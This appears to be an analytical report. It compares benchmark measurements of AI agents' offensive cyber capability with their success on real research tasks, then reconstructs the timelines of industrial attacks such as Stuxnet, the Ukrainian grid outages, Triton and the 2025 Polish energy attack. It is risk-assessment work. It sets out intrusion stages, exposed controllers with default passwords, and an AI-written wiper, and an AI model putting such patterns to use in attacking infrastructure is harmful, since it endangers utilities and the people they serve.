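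In 2026 Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, published a larger study with ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a summary of a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, puts this horizon at 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6. Both models are above both trend lines, so the horizon may now be doubling faster than every 5.7 months.

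The two studies' results cannot be combined into a single trend. An increase from six minutes in July 2025 to three hours in February 2026 would mean that the horizon doubled every six weeks, several times faster than either study found. Most of the increase presumably comes from differences in the tasks, the human completion times and the testing conditions.

An agent's measured horizon also depends on how much text it may use, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours on cyber tasks with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At Lyptus's doubling time, that increase equals about ten months of progress. Some of the difference between the 12-hour horizon on software and the three-hour horizon on cyber tasks could therefore come from the token allowance rather than the type of work.

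### The UK government's series

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures cyber horizons at 80% success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers self-contained tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code or exploiting a flaw in a website. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the tasks range from those for a novice with some technical background, such as a data analyst, to those that typically need deep knowledge of security.

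In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon at 80% success had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software data at the same success rate.

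Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they belong to a new, faster trend or are an isolated break from the old one. AISI's suite, like METR's old one, has too few hard tasks to measure how far above the trend the two models are. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

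AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task, a deliberately low limit that lets it compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that more would still help, especially with recent models. The limit may therefore lower the measured horizons and hide some of their growth. Only cost would limit how many tokens an attacker could use.

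| Measurement | Success rate | Tokens per task | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 2.5 million | | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 2.5 million | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 50% | 2 million | 3.1 hours (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 5.7 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 50% | 10 million | 10.5 hours (GPT-5.3 Codex) | |

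These horizons describe separate tasks, and an agent that does well on them may still be unable to combine them. Lyptus gives GPT-5.3 Codex a horizon of up to 10.5 hours. In *Model Evaluation*, a report by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, the same model performed strongly on individual tasks but completed none of the scenarios in a benchmark of multi-stage operations. Its performance dropped when the work required prolonged coordination or decisions under time pressure.

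Attackers may also prefer a weaker model that they can download and run themselves, where the developer can't see what they do. Lyptus found that such models trail the best closed ones by only about 5.7 months, or one doubling of the time horizon. On AISI's tasks, the downloadable GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out four months earlier.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

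Researchers at OpenAI give agents tasks throughout the workday, and the company has twice published how often the agents succeed. Nobody designed these tasks as tests, so they lack the clear instructions and automatic scoring of a benchmark.

For its September 2026 post, OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each task would take a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. The analysis excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. In the last six months of data, however, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, whereas METR's agents work without any.

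In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate, so an agent that usually fails at such tasks when working alone could still meet it.

The November post covers work without intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two- to four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks.

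METR's formula can turn these rates into rough horizons. In October, the natural logarithm of the odds of success was −0.16 for the shorter tasks and −0.62 for the longer ones. If the typical task takes 2 hours 50 minutes in the shorter group and twice that in the longer group, each doubling of length lowers the logarithm by 0.46, which is close to the 0.41 for Opus 4.6 on METR's own tasks. Success falls with length in much the same way in both settings, but it starts far lower at OpenAI.

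| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | About 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About a year and a half |

The 50% horizon for October is the most reliable of the four because it lies within the range of the data. It is about an eighteenth of the roughly 40 hours that the best models reach on METR's tasks. Both 80% horizons are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups. The growth rates are also uncertain because the tasks changed from month to month. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may reflect which tasks researchers chose to give the agents. Success rates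 would rise even with no improvement in the models if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. The figures would understate progress if researchers instead gave them harder tasks over time.

Success also varies widely with the kind of work. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar also reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These rates do not separate long tasks from short ones, so monitoring may score well partly because it is quick. Even so, the low rate for writing code fits poorly with the view that agents struggle only with judgement, since benchmarks show them to be best at code.

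### Naam's 16 minutes and nine minutes

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart is similar to OpenAI's but covers only one period.

Naam's figure of 16 minutes is higher than OpenAI's unadjusted data would give. He raised it because some failures may not be the agent's fault. A researcher may have asked for something ambiguous or impossible, or the agent's tools may have broken. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment does not change his overall conclusions much. The 16 minutes in the table above come from two success rates with no such adjustment, so the match with Naam's figure is partly luck.

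Such an adjustment is reasonable, because impossible requests greatly lower the measured 80% horizon. If 15% of the requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With October's slope, this would cut the 80% horizon to an eighth of its value, but the 50% horizon only to about three fifths. A modest number of impossible requests can therefore make a capable agent appear to have an 80% horizon of a few minutes.

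Naam estimates benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores a model's general ability. Among the models that METR has measured, five points on the index correspond to about one doubling of the 80% horizon, so the score can be used to estimate a model's horizon without a METR test. The estimate is nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real-work figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its real-work figure.

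Those are extrapolations, but the gap remains without them. On METR's chart, Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours. That is still 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google, even though Mythos Preview dates from early 2026.

Naam concedes that exponential growth soon closes such gaps, since a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at the November doubling time of 3.6 months. His stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. The rough calculation above suggests that this horizon doubles only every year and a half, in which case five doublings would take more than seven years.

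The same calculation gives a doubling time of about five months at 50% success, which is not far from the benchmark trend. The case for a widening gap therefore depends mostly on the 80% figures, which are the most sensitive to impossible requests and to changes in what researchers delegate. On METR's own tasks, the 80% horizon barely changed for much of 2025 and then jumped with the next model, so four slow months at OpenAI are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

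### Why agents do worse on real work

Part of the gap may arise because the hours measure different people's time. METR times newcomers to the code, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. If the hours in OpenAI's data are those of maintainers, the 33-fold gap would shrink to 6.6-fold at a ratio of 5 and to 1.8-fold at a ratio of 18. Google's 41-fold gap would shrink to 8.2-fold or 2.3-fold. Naam accepts that experts in a field may be up to ten times faster but argues that his gaps are larger than that.

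However, OpenAI describes its hours only as the estimated time "a human would take", so they may not be the hours an insider would need. If the classifier estimated an outsider's time, the insiders' speed explains little.

The insiders are fast because they know things nobody has written down, such as why a system works as it does or what a colleague tried last month. An agent that lacks this context may solve the wrong problem or break something it was not told about. METR's tasks come with complete written instructions, so the agent needs less of this background. Missing context could explain why agents do so badly on code for OpenAI's serving systems, which has to fit into a large body of existing software. But the missing context is largely the same unwritten knowledge that makes the insiders fast, so it should not count as a separate explanation.

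Ambiguous goals add to the difficulty. A researcher may ask for an experiment without having decided what would count as a useful result. A colleague would ask for clarification, but an agent working without intervention has to guess. METR's tasks largely exclude this problem because they are scored automatically.

Many research results are also hard to check. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers complain that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that people must review closely. A task that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to fix. The September data probably understate this difficulty, because OpenAI removed the tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine.

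Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. A direct test would give an agent the same real task twice, once as the researcher wrote it and once with the missing context and a clear goal. It would also time an insider and a newcomer on the task.

### What defenders of the benchmark answer

Few of the benchmark's defenders claim that an agent with a 12-hour horizon can replace a person for 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calls human time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive, but does not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. She works at METR, and her reasons for caution are much the same as METR's.

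She puts more weight on the direction of progress. In January 2026 she forecast a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecast was much too low. By November the best models were at about 40 hours. Her forecast suggests that even people who know the benchmark's flaws well can underestimate how fast its results will rise, but it isn't evidence about work outside the benchmark.

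Part of the disagreement is about how others use the measure. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review said people had often misinterpreted METR's original chart because its measures are complex. *AI 2027* stated its projections in METR's units and warned that real tasks might look very different, as Naam acknowledges. He says that its original scenario overestimates the length of real-world tasks by a factor of more than 100. That criticism is fair against anyone who reads the scenario as a forecast of ordinary work, but weaker against a projection about benchmark tasks.

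Agents can be useful even when their horizon on real work is short. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers surveyed would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a 2024 model and the help of a mid-career engineer. Two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at their busiest times. They can tolerate frequent failures, more than an intruder in a defended network can, because a person checks the results and a failed attempt mainly wastes money and time.

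## How long the best-documented attacks on industrial systems took

The best-documented attacks on industrial systems took between 11 days and more than four and a half years. The shortest was on a Polish heating plant, where attackers stopped a steam turbine in December 2025. The longest was Stuxnet, the program that broke centrifuges in Iran. Investigators worked out both durations afterwards from partial evidence. In most of the cases below, the evidence is consistent with at least two start dates, and counting from the earliest rather than the latest makes the attack nearly twice as long or more.

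### The counting rule

Each duration runs from the earliest known access to the target or preparation for the attack until the first physical effect. If there was no physical effect, or its date is unknown, the duration ends when the attack was discovered.

Some start dates are better supported than others. A start date is known if it comes from a dated trace that clearly belongs to the attack, and inferred if it comes from an earlier email or intrusion that investigators think was part of it. Where attackers destroyed older traces, the earliest surviving trace gives only a lower bound on the duration. Several cases have a doubtful early start date and a better-supported later one, so the table after the timelines gives both.

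Some campaigns continue after they are discovered, so ending every count at discovery would understate how long they took. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer examines five cyber operations in Ukraine that researchers attribute to Russia. Two were attacks on the power grid, and he records that both were discovered prematurely but still cut the power.

Maschmeyer counts from the start of an operation's development to its end. That would be the best measure of how long an attack takes to build, but outsiders rarely see development begin. He gives 19 months for the Ukrainian outage of December 2015, which puts the start in May 2014, the month of the earliest email on Idaho National Laboratory's list. In practice, then, his count also seems to start from the first visible trace.

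A campaign can also last much longer than any one of its parts. If a group spends eight months inside one power company and then attacks a neighbouring plant within a week, the plant's records show a one-week attack, even though the group may have needed the eight months to learn how to do it. The shortest durations below are for attacks like the one on the neighbouring plant.

### Stuxnet, 2005 to 2010

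Stuxnet came to light in July 2010, and the oldest version known at the time dated from 2009. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) warned in *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis for the security company Symantec, that they expected to revise their account as new information emerged. In 2013, Symantec identified an older version, Stuxnet 0.5, which had operated between 2007 and 2009, with signs of activity as early as 2005.

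The firmest early date is November 2007, when someone submitted a copy of version 0.5 to a public malware-scanning service. The evidence for November 2005 is weaker because it comes from the registration of a server that the program contacted, which could have happened long before the program was finished. Engadget's *Symantec* (2013), a news report on the finding, says the program may have been "in development or active" from that month, which leaves open whether anything had reached Iran. Neither the date of first access to the enrichment plant at Natanz nor the date when the program reached the plant's controllers is public.

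The physical effect is hard to date too. *Stuxnet's creators may have had an earlier, stealthier plan* (Robertson, 2013) puts the sabotage between 2009 and 2010 and reports that it apparently broke more than 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges. Without a date for the first broken centrifuge, we can only measure the attack up to its discovery in July 2010, which was 32 months after the scanned copy and 56 months after the server registration.

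It is also debatable whether Stuxnet was one operation. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner 2013), which summarises three years of forensic work, describes two very different versions. The older one targeted valves, while the newer one changed how the centrifuges ran. If they were separate operations, the second lasted only about 13 months, from June 2009, when its developers built the first known copy, to its discovery. However, the dates suggest a planned handover, so I would count them as one campaign. The older version was programmed to stop spreading after 4 July 2009, and the new one was ready twelve days before that.

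The earlier version may also have caused damage that nobody noticed. Engadget describes its method as cruder than the later one and likely to cause wider chaos, but Robertson reports that Langner considers the earlier plan stealthier. If Langner is right, the first physical effect could have come well before 2009, and the time from preparation to effect would be shorter than either figure above.

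Maschmeyer, citing Symantec, writes that Stuxnet took five years to develop. Version 0.5 was already operating in 2007, so Stuxnet was in use for some of those years. Five years is a reasonable estimate for the whole campaign but probably too long for developing a first working version.

### The Ukrainian outages of 2015 and 2016

The first Ukrainian campaign ended with attacks on three regional power companies on 23 December 2015. At about 3:30 p.m., operators at one of the companies saw their cursors moving by themselves. The three attacks began within 30 minutes of each other. Staff restored power within six hours by sending engineers to the substations, but the companies were still operating the breakers by hand two months later.

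When the attack began is much less certain. A team from several US agencies interviewed staff in Ukraine at six organisations that had experienced the intrusions, but it could not independently review the technical evidence, according to ICS-CERT's public alert, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016). The alert gives no date for first access. The usual start dates are based on the emails that delivered the malware found at all three companies, and the alert leaves open whether that malware played any part in the attack.

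Idaho National Laboratory's earliest date is based on an email that reached one of the three companies on 12 May 2014. The email was part of a wave aimed at Ukraine's railway administration, and the other two companies may never have received it, so it is weak evidence that a coordinated attack on all three had begun. The laboratory's count of 575 days also doesn't match the email, which arrived 590 days before the outage. The two-week difference hardly matters, but it shows that the exact number of days is not very meaningful.

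The March 2015 email is a better-supported starting point, because it was aimed at grid operators and E-ISAC's chart of the attack begins that month. A successful email that spring would also fit E-ISAC's estimate that the attackers had access for more than six months. The starting point is still an inference, because no published log connects that email to the people who opened the breakers.

Only the order of the stages between March and December is public. The attackers first collected passwords and took over the office systems, then used the companies' remote connections to enter the control network. There they learned to operate three different control systems, one at each company. They also prepared faulty software to disable communication equipment in the substations. E-ISAC has high confidence that they tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

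The second outage came on 17 December 2016, when a single transmission substation in northern Kyiv lost power (Park and Walstrom, *Cyberattack on Critical Infrastructure*, 2017). Engineers restored power within 75 minutes, according to Maschmeyer. The attack is well known for its malware, which could operate grid equipment automatically. The analyses that the security companies ESET and Dragos published in June 2017 focus mainly on this malware, as does E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017). The malware shows what the attackers had built but not when they got in.

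Maschmeyer puts this operation at 31 months. Counting back from December 2016 again gives May 2014, so his timelines for the two grid attacks appear to start at the same point. That is reasonable if the same group drew on the same early work, but it means the first 19 months count towards both attacks, so the two figures are not independent measurements of how long a grid attack takes.

The Kyiv intrusion may have started later. Idaho National Laboratory mentions another round of malicious emails in January 2016, after the first outage. If the intrusion began with one of them, it took about 11 months. This start is also inferred, and the laboratory does not connect the emails to the Kyiv substation. The two outages were 360 days apart, so unless the attackers were already inside the transmission company in 2015, they took no more than a year to get from first access to causing the outage.

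### Triton, 2017

In 2017 attackers reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. This separate set of controllers shuts a process down when it becomes dangerous, so disabling it removes the protection against an explosion or a toxic release. The malware, which researchers call Triton, triggered plant shutdowns in June and August. The attackers probably wanted neither, since each drew attention to the controllers. Staff took the first for an ordinary fault, and only the second led investigators to the malware.

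FireEye, whose Mandiant unit investigated the attack, reported in 2019 that the intruders had been in the network for almost a year before they reached the computer used to program the safety system. By that account, they entered around mid-2016, about a year before the first shutdown. Press accounts date the first entry into the company's office network to 2014, which would make the duration about three years.

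In an indictment made public in March 2022, US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian state research institute over acts between May and September 2017. Prosecutors list what they believe they can prove against a named person, and these charges centre on the final stage of the campaign, when someone was installing the malware. The five months are therefore not the length of the whole campaign, and the indictment gives little evidence of how long the preparation took.

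### FrostyGoop, 2023 to 2024

On 22 January 2024, during freezing weather, more than 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv lost heating. Repairs took almost two days. Dragos found the malware behind the outage that April, named it FrostyGoop, and published a timeline of the attack in July.

Unusually, several stages of this attack are dated. The attackers possibly gained access on 17 April 2023, and three days later they installed a way to get back in. They stole login details in November and December, and on 22 January 2024 they sent the commands that disrupted the heating. The attack took 280 days from first access to disruption, or just over nine months, which is close to the figure for the 2015 outage if that attack is counted from March.

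Dragos qualifies the start with "possibly", so it is inferred rather than known. There is no reported activity between late April and November. Published reports do not show whether the attackers spent those months studying the heating system from outside, working on the malware or doing something else.

### Poland, December 2025

The newest cases have the fullest public documentation. In Poland on 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, two plants that produce both heat and electricity, and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer security incidents, has published separate reconstructions for the different sites. Its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls this the first purely destructive cyberattack on the country's energy sector.

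The larger of the two plants supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* dates the first signs of an intruder there to between March and May 2025. The intruder looked for industrial control systems, took screenshots and, in the second half of July, copied the organisation's database of login details. Activity then stopped until late in the year. The earliest remote logins that CERT Polska lists for the campaign date from November. On the morning of 29 December, the attackers launched a program that destroys data. Security software halted it after it had started on more than 100 machines, and a second attempt that day with a modified version also failed. The attackers targeted the plant's data rather than its turbines, so the count ends with the blocked attack instead of a physical effect.

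The attack took seven to ten months if the spring intruder and the December attacker were the same, and otherwise the known part took one to two months. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that they were the same. It points out that the first intruder took a specific interest in control systems and then did nothing with the stolen login details, which would suit a patient attacker with a single plan. Leaving the login details unused would also fit an intruder who lost interest or passed the access to somebody else.

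The attackers seem to have added the destructive program late. According to the dates in its files, they built it on 26 December, three days before using it, and built the modified versions on the afternoon of the attack. CERT Polska warns that such dates are easy to forge, although these fit the other events. CERT Polska also thinks that a language model probably wrote most of the similar program used against the manufacturing company.

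The earliest dated trace of the attackers at the wind and solar farms is from 8 December, when they changed settings on an operator's computer. On 25 December they scanned the networks of all the sites that used one manufacturer's controllers. Four days later they damaged equipment at every site. The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

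These dates give a minimum duration of 21 days. The attackers reset the device that guarded each site's network, and CERT Polska could not recover complete logs from any of these devices. Some of them had earlier been open to intrusion for long periods. The attackers had also obtained a version of the controllers' software that none of the sites used, so at least part of the preparation happened elsewhere.

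CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* covers the smaller heating plant, which serves about 50,000 people. The attackers reached it from a wind farm whose network they already controlled. They began searching the connecting network on 18 December and tried unsuccessfully to get into the plant's firewall. On 21 December they scanned the plant's internal network, and on 25 December they connected to three controllers. On 29 December they were active from about 5:30 to 10:10 a.m. A steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped at around 7:00. The operators began repairs half an hour later, while the attackers were still in the network, and customers kept their heating.

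The shortest duration here, eleven days, is also a lower bound. In one part of the network, the scan on 21 December began at the address of the plant's main supervisory system, which suggests that the attackers already knew where it was. The eleven days also exclude their earlier work at the wind farm. CERT Polska attributes the attacks on the farms, the larger plant and the manufacturer to a single attacker, and the route into the smaller plant ran through one of the farms. On that evidence, the attacks in Poland were one campaign, which lasted seven to ten months if the spring intrusion was part of it.

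### The durations side by side

| Case | End of count | Earliest proposed start | Duration | Better-supported start | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | July 2010 (discovery) | November 2005, inferred | 56 months | November 2007, known | 32 months |
| Ukraine | 23 December 2015 | May 2014, inferred | 19 months | March 2015, inferred | Almost 9 months |
| Kyiv | 17 December 2016 | May 2014, inferred | 31 months | January 2016, inferred | About 11 months |
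| Triton | June 2017 | 2014, inferred | About 3 years | Mid-2016, inferred | About a year |
| FrostyGoop | 22 January 2024 | April 2023, inferred | 9 months | Same | 9 months |
| Poland, larger plant | 29 December 2025 (attack blocked) | March to May 2025, inferred | 7 to 10 months | November 2025, known | 1 to 2 months |
| Poland, wind and solar farms | 29 December 2025 | 8 December 2025, lower bound | 21 days | Same | 21 days |
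| Poland, smaller plant | 29 December 2025 | 18 December 2025, lower bound | 11 days | Same | 11 days |

The table covers six campaigns if the three Polish rows are treated as one, using the larger plant's dates. The median duration is about 25 months measured from the earliest proposed start dates, and about 10 months measured from the better-supported ones. A claim that "attacks on industrial systems take about two years" could therefore be too high by a factor of about 2.5.

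The durations are only weak evidence that attackers have become faster, although they seem to shrink from 56 months for Stuxnet to less than a year for the attacks of 2024 and 2025. Damaging specialised machines in a secret plant, as Stuxnet did, is harder than switching equipment off or making it unusable, as happened in the attack in Poland. In the column of better-supported starts, the four campaigns between Stuxnet and Poland all took between nine months and a year, with no clear trend.

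### Attacks that never enter the record

The turbine at the smaller Polish plant stopped during maintenance, and the operators blamed a contractor's engineers. They reported the stoppage for information only. According to The Record, CERT Polska opened a full investigation into this low-priority report because of the other attacks on the same day. The investigation took more than three months. If the attackers had hit only this plant, the operators would probably still blame the contractor.

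Other plants may have had similar attacks that nobody recognised. These would tend to be small and brief, because an attack that has a minor effect on a single plant is the easiest to mistake for a fault. The record therefore probably misses many fast attacks, which would make the typical attack look longer than it is.

The table also omits campaigns that never reached a physical effect. ICS-CERT found that three other Ukrainian organisations had suffered intrusions alongside the three power companies in 2015, with no effect on their operations. The attackers may have spent just as long inside them. Much longer intrusions are also missing, including the Volt Typhoon group's years of quiet access to US infrastructure. Leaving these cases out makes the typical intrusion look shorter, but it has less effect on estimates of how long an attack takes when the attacker intends to finish it.

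### Starts that are too late or too early

The shortest durations come from the sites where the attackers destroyed the most evidence. They reset equipment at the Polish wind and solar farms, and at the smaller plant they disabled the controller they had used to get in. The plant's staff then erased more logs when they restored their controllers to factory settings to get the turbine running again. Part of the timeline survives only because a router at the wind farm ran old software that kept its event log through a reset. At the larger plant, the logs reached back to the spring. The difference between 11 days and ten months may reflect differences in the surviving evidence as much as differences in the attackers' speed.

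An investigator can also make the opposite mistake and date the start of an attack too early. A large power company receives malicious emails all the time, so a search of its archives after an outage will almost always find one from a year or two before. Idaho National Laboratory treats the frequency of such emails in Ukraine as a reason to think that one of them gave the attackers access for the 2015 attack. That frequency is reasonable evidence of how the attackers got in, but the more of these emails there were, the weaker any one of them is as evidence of when the campaign began.

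These errors could make the durations too short or too long, and their net effect is unpredictable. Stuxnet's known history grew longer when Symantec found an older version, and the same could happen to any case in the table. But the May 2014 email may have had nothing to do with the 2015 outage, so I would use nine months for that attack and treat 19 months as an upper estimate.

### Very few cases and fewer attackers

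Six campaigns are too few to estimate the typical duration precisely. If they were a random sample of all serious attacks, each would have an even chance of falling above or below the true median, and all six would fall on the same side about 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶). The range from the shortest to the longest would therefore contain the true median about 97% of the time, while any narrower range between two of the six would contain it less than 95% of the time. Using the earliest starts, the full range is about nine months to 56 months.

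The six campaigns are not a random sample, because a handful of groups carried them out. Maschmeyer attributes both Ukrainian grid attacks to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. The Triton indictment names an employee of a Russian state institute. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* reports that CERT Polska links the servers behind the Polish attack to a different Russian group, often called Static Tundra, while other security companies suspect Sandworm. If those companies are right, Sandworm carried out three of the six campaigns, and its habits strongly affect any average.

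The targets are just as concentrated, with three of the six campaigns hitting Ukraine and none hitting a Western country before December 2025. Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, said he knew of no other destructive cyberattack on the energy sector in any NATO or EU country, according to SecurityWeek. The record contains almost no evidence of how long a criminal group, or any attacker without a state's patience and money, would need to cause the same physical effects.

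## Attacks that took hours or days, and access held for years

In May 2021, a criminal group halted the largest fuel pipeline in the United States eight days after its first known login. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, kept access to some American infrastructure for at least five years with no reported attempt to disrupt it. Neither case fits the premise that serious attacks on industrial systems take months. The criminals were fast because they never had to learn how a pipeline works. Volt Typhoon's five years are how long it stayed hidden, which is a poor guide to how long an attack takes to prepare.

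### Controllers open to the internet

On 22 November 2023, a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers began breaking into controllers at US water facilities. *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors*, an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, links the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The controllers' owners had left them reachable from the internet, probably with the manufacturer's default password, so the attackers could skip most of the intrusion stage. They put an anti-Israeli message on the screens of the controllers, which are made by Unitronics, an Israeli company.

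A few victims lost water. On 25 November, the attackers reportedly stopped a pump on a line that carries drinking water from Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, to two townships (Secureworks, *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*). An attack in rural Ireland left about 160 households without water for two days (The Record, *Two-day water outage in remote Irish region caused by pro-Iran hackers*). In December, CISA still did not know whether the attackers had intended to go deeper into the American systems or had done so.

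The pump at Aliquippa stopped three days after the first known intrusion in the United States, but nobody has published when the attackers first reached the controller there. CISA had seen related activity since at least October, and Secureworks links the group to attacks as early as February 2022. Secureworks also calls the campaign "likely opportunistic". If so, the attackers looked for a type of device, took whichever ones they found exposed, and spent little of that earlier time on any single victim.

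The Norwegian case is even harder to time. On 7 April 2025, hackers opened a flood gate at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, and released 500 litres of water a second for four hours before anyone stopped them. Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers, according to Insurance Journal's *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in April* (2025). The four hours cover only the release of water, and how long the hackers had access before they opened the gate isn't public.

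Four hours at that rate comes to 7,200 cubic metres, or about three Olympic swimming pools. The riverbed could have taken 40 times the flow, according to WaterISAC's *Threat Actors' Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025), and the valve was already fully open. The dam doesn't generate electricity, according to Hackread's *Norway Blames Pro-Russian Hackers for Dam Cyberattack*. The head of the security service said the hackers wanted to spread fear, and a harmless release of water may have been enough to do that.

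These attacks were quick and had small effects largely because the attackers took over whatever controllers were exposed, which in these cases ran a pump, a valve or a village water supply. They could switch equipment on or off without studying the process, but they would have had to study it to plan serious damage. The small effects were also partly luck, since an exposed controller could just as well run something dangerous.

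### A pipeline stopped from the office network

The pipeline shutdown had much larger consequences, although the attackers did not cause it directly. Carmakal (2021), in *Prepared Statement*, told Congress that the security company Mandiant had traced the intrusion to 29 April 2021, when someone logged in to Colonial Pipeline's network with an employee's username and password. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on an office system. The attackers had installed ransomware, which encrypts data so that they can demand payment for the key.

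Colonial's own staff then stopped the pipeline to keep the malware from reaching the control network. They had shut all 5,500 miles by 6:10 a.m., about 70 minutes after the discovery, according to the company's chief executive, Joseph Blount (*Testimony of Joseph Blount*, 2021). The pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast. It began returning to full service on the evening of 12 May, after panic buying and shortages.

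In the two-stage model of industrial attacks, the attackers completed only the first stage. The company itself stopped pumping because, as Blount explained, it did not yet know where the attack had started or how far it had spread. It might have kept pumping if it could have shown within an hour that its control network was clean. The relevant duration for this kind of attack is therefore the time it takes to break into an ordinary office network, since the attackers do no work on the industrial process.

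The full effort, however, took longer than eight days. The criminals belonged to DarkSide, a service that supplied ransomware to partners for a share of the profits. It had been operating since August 2020, so the intruders didn't have to write the software in that time. Carmakal also called the April login the earliest evidence found "to date", and the company did not know how the attackers had obtained the password.

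### Access without an attack

CISA (2024) and its partner agencies found signs that Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' office networks for at least five years. The agencies think the group is holding that access for use in "a major crisis or conflict with the United States", according to TechTarget's *CISA Volt Typhoon had access to some US targets for 5 years*.

One victim of Volt Typhoon was the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts. Dragos says in SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* that the group had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days, since February 2023. The utility discovered the intrusion shortly before Thanksgiving, at most 295 days after February 1, so the figure may include the time taken to remove the intruders. They had been collecting data on control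 systems, and Dragos believes they wanted operating procedures and the layout of the grid. Dragos' *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton's Grid* (2025) places some of their activity close to the control equipment, but there was no disruptive attack.

The utility learned of the intrusion from an FBI phone call, according to The Record. If the FBI had called in June, the same intruders with the same plans would have had a dwell time of about four months. Dwell time also depends on what the intruders intend to do. If Volt Typhoon is waiting for a war, its access has lasted five years partly because no war has started.

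The five years are also a poor measure of the work involved, since an intruder who spends an hour a week maintaining access works only 260 hours in that time.

Some of that work could still contribute to a later attack. CISA describes extensive reconnaissance before the group's intrusions, and the data taken from Littleton is the kind that attackers need for the second stage. An intruder who already has such data and a way in could strike soon after deciding to. That attack would look years long if measured from first access, but the victim might have only days between the intruder's decision and the effect.

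### Fourteen days and 42 days

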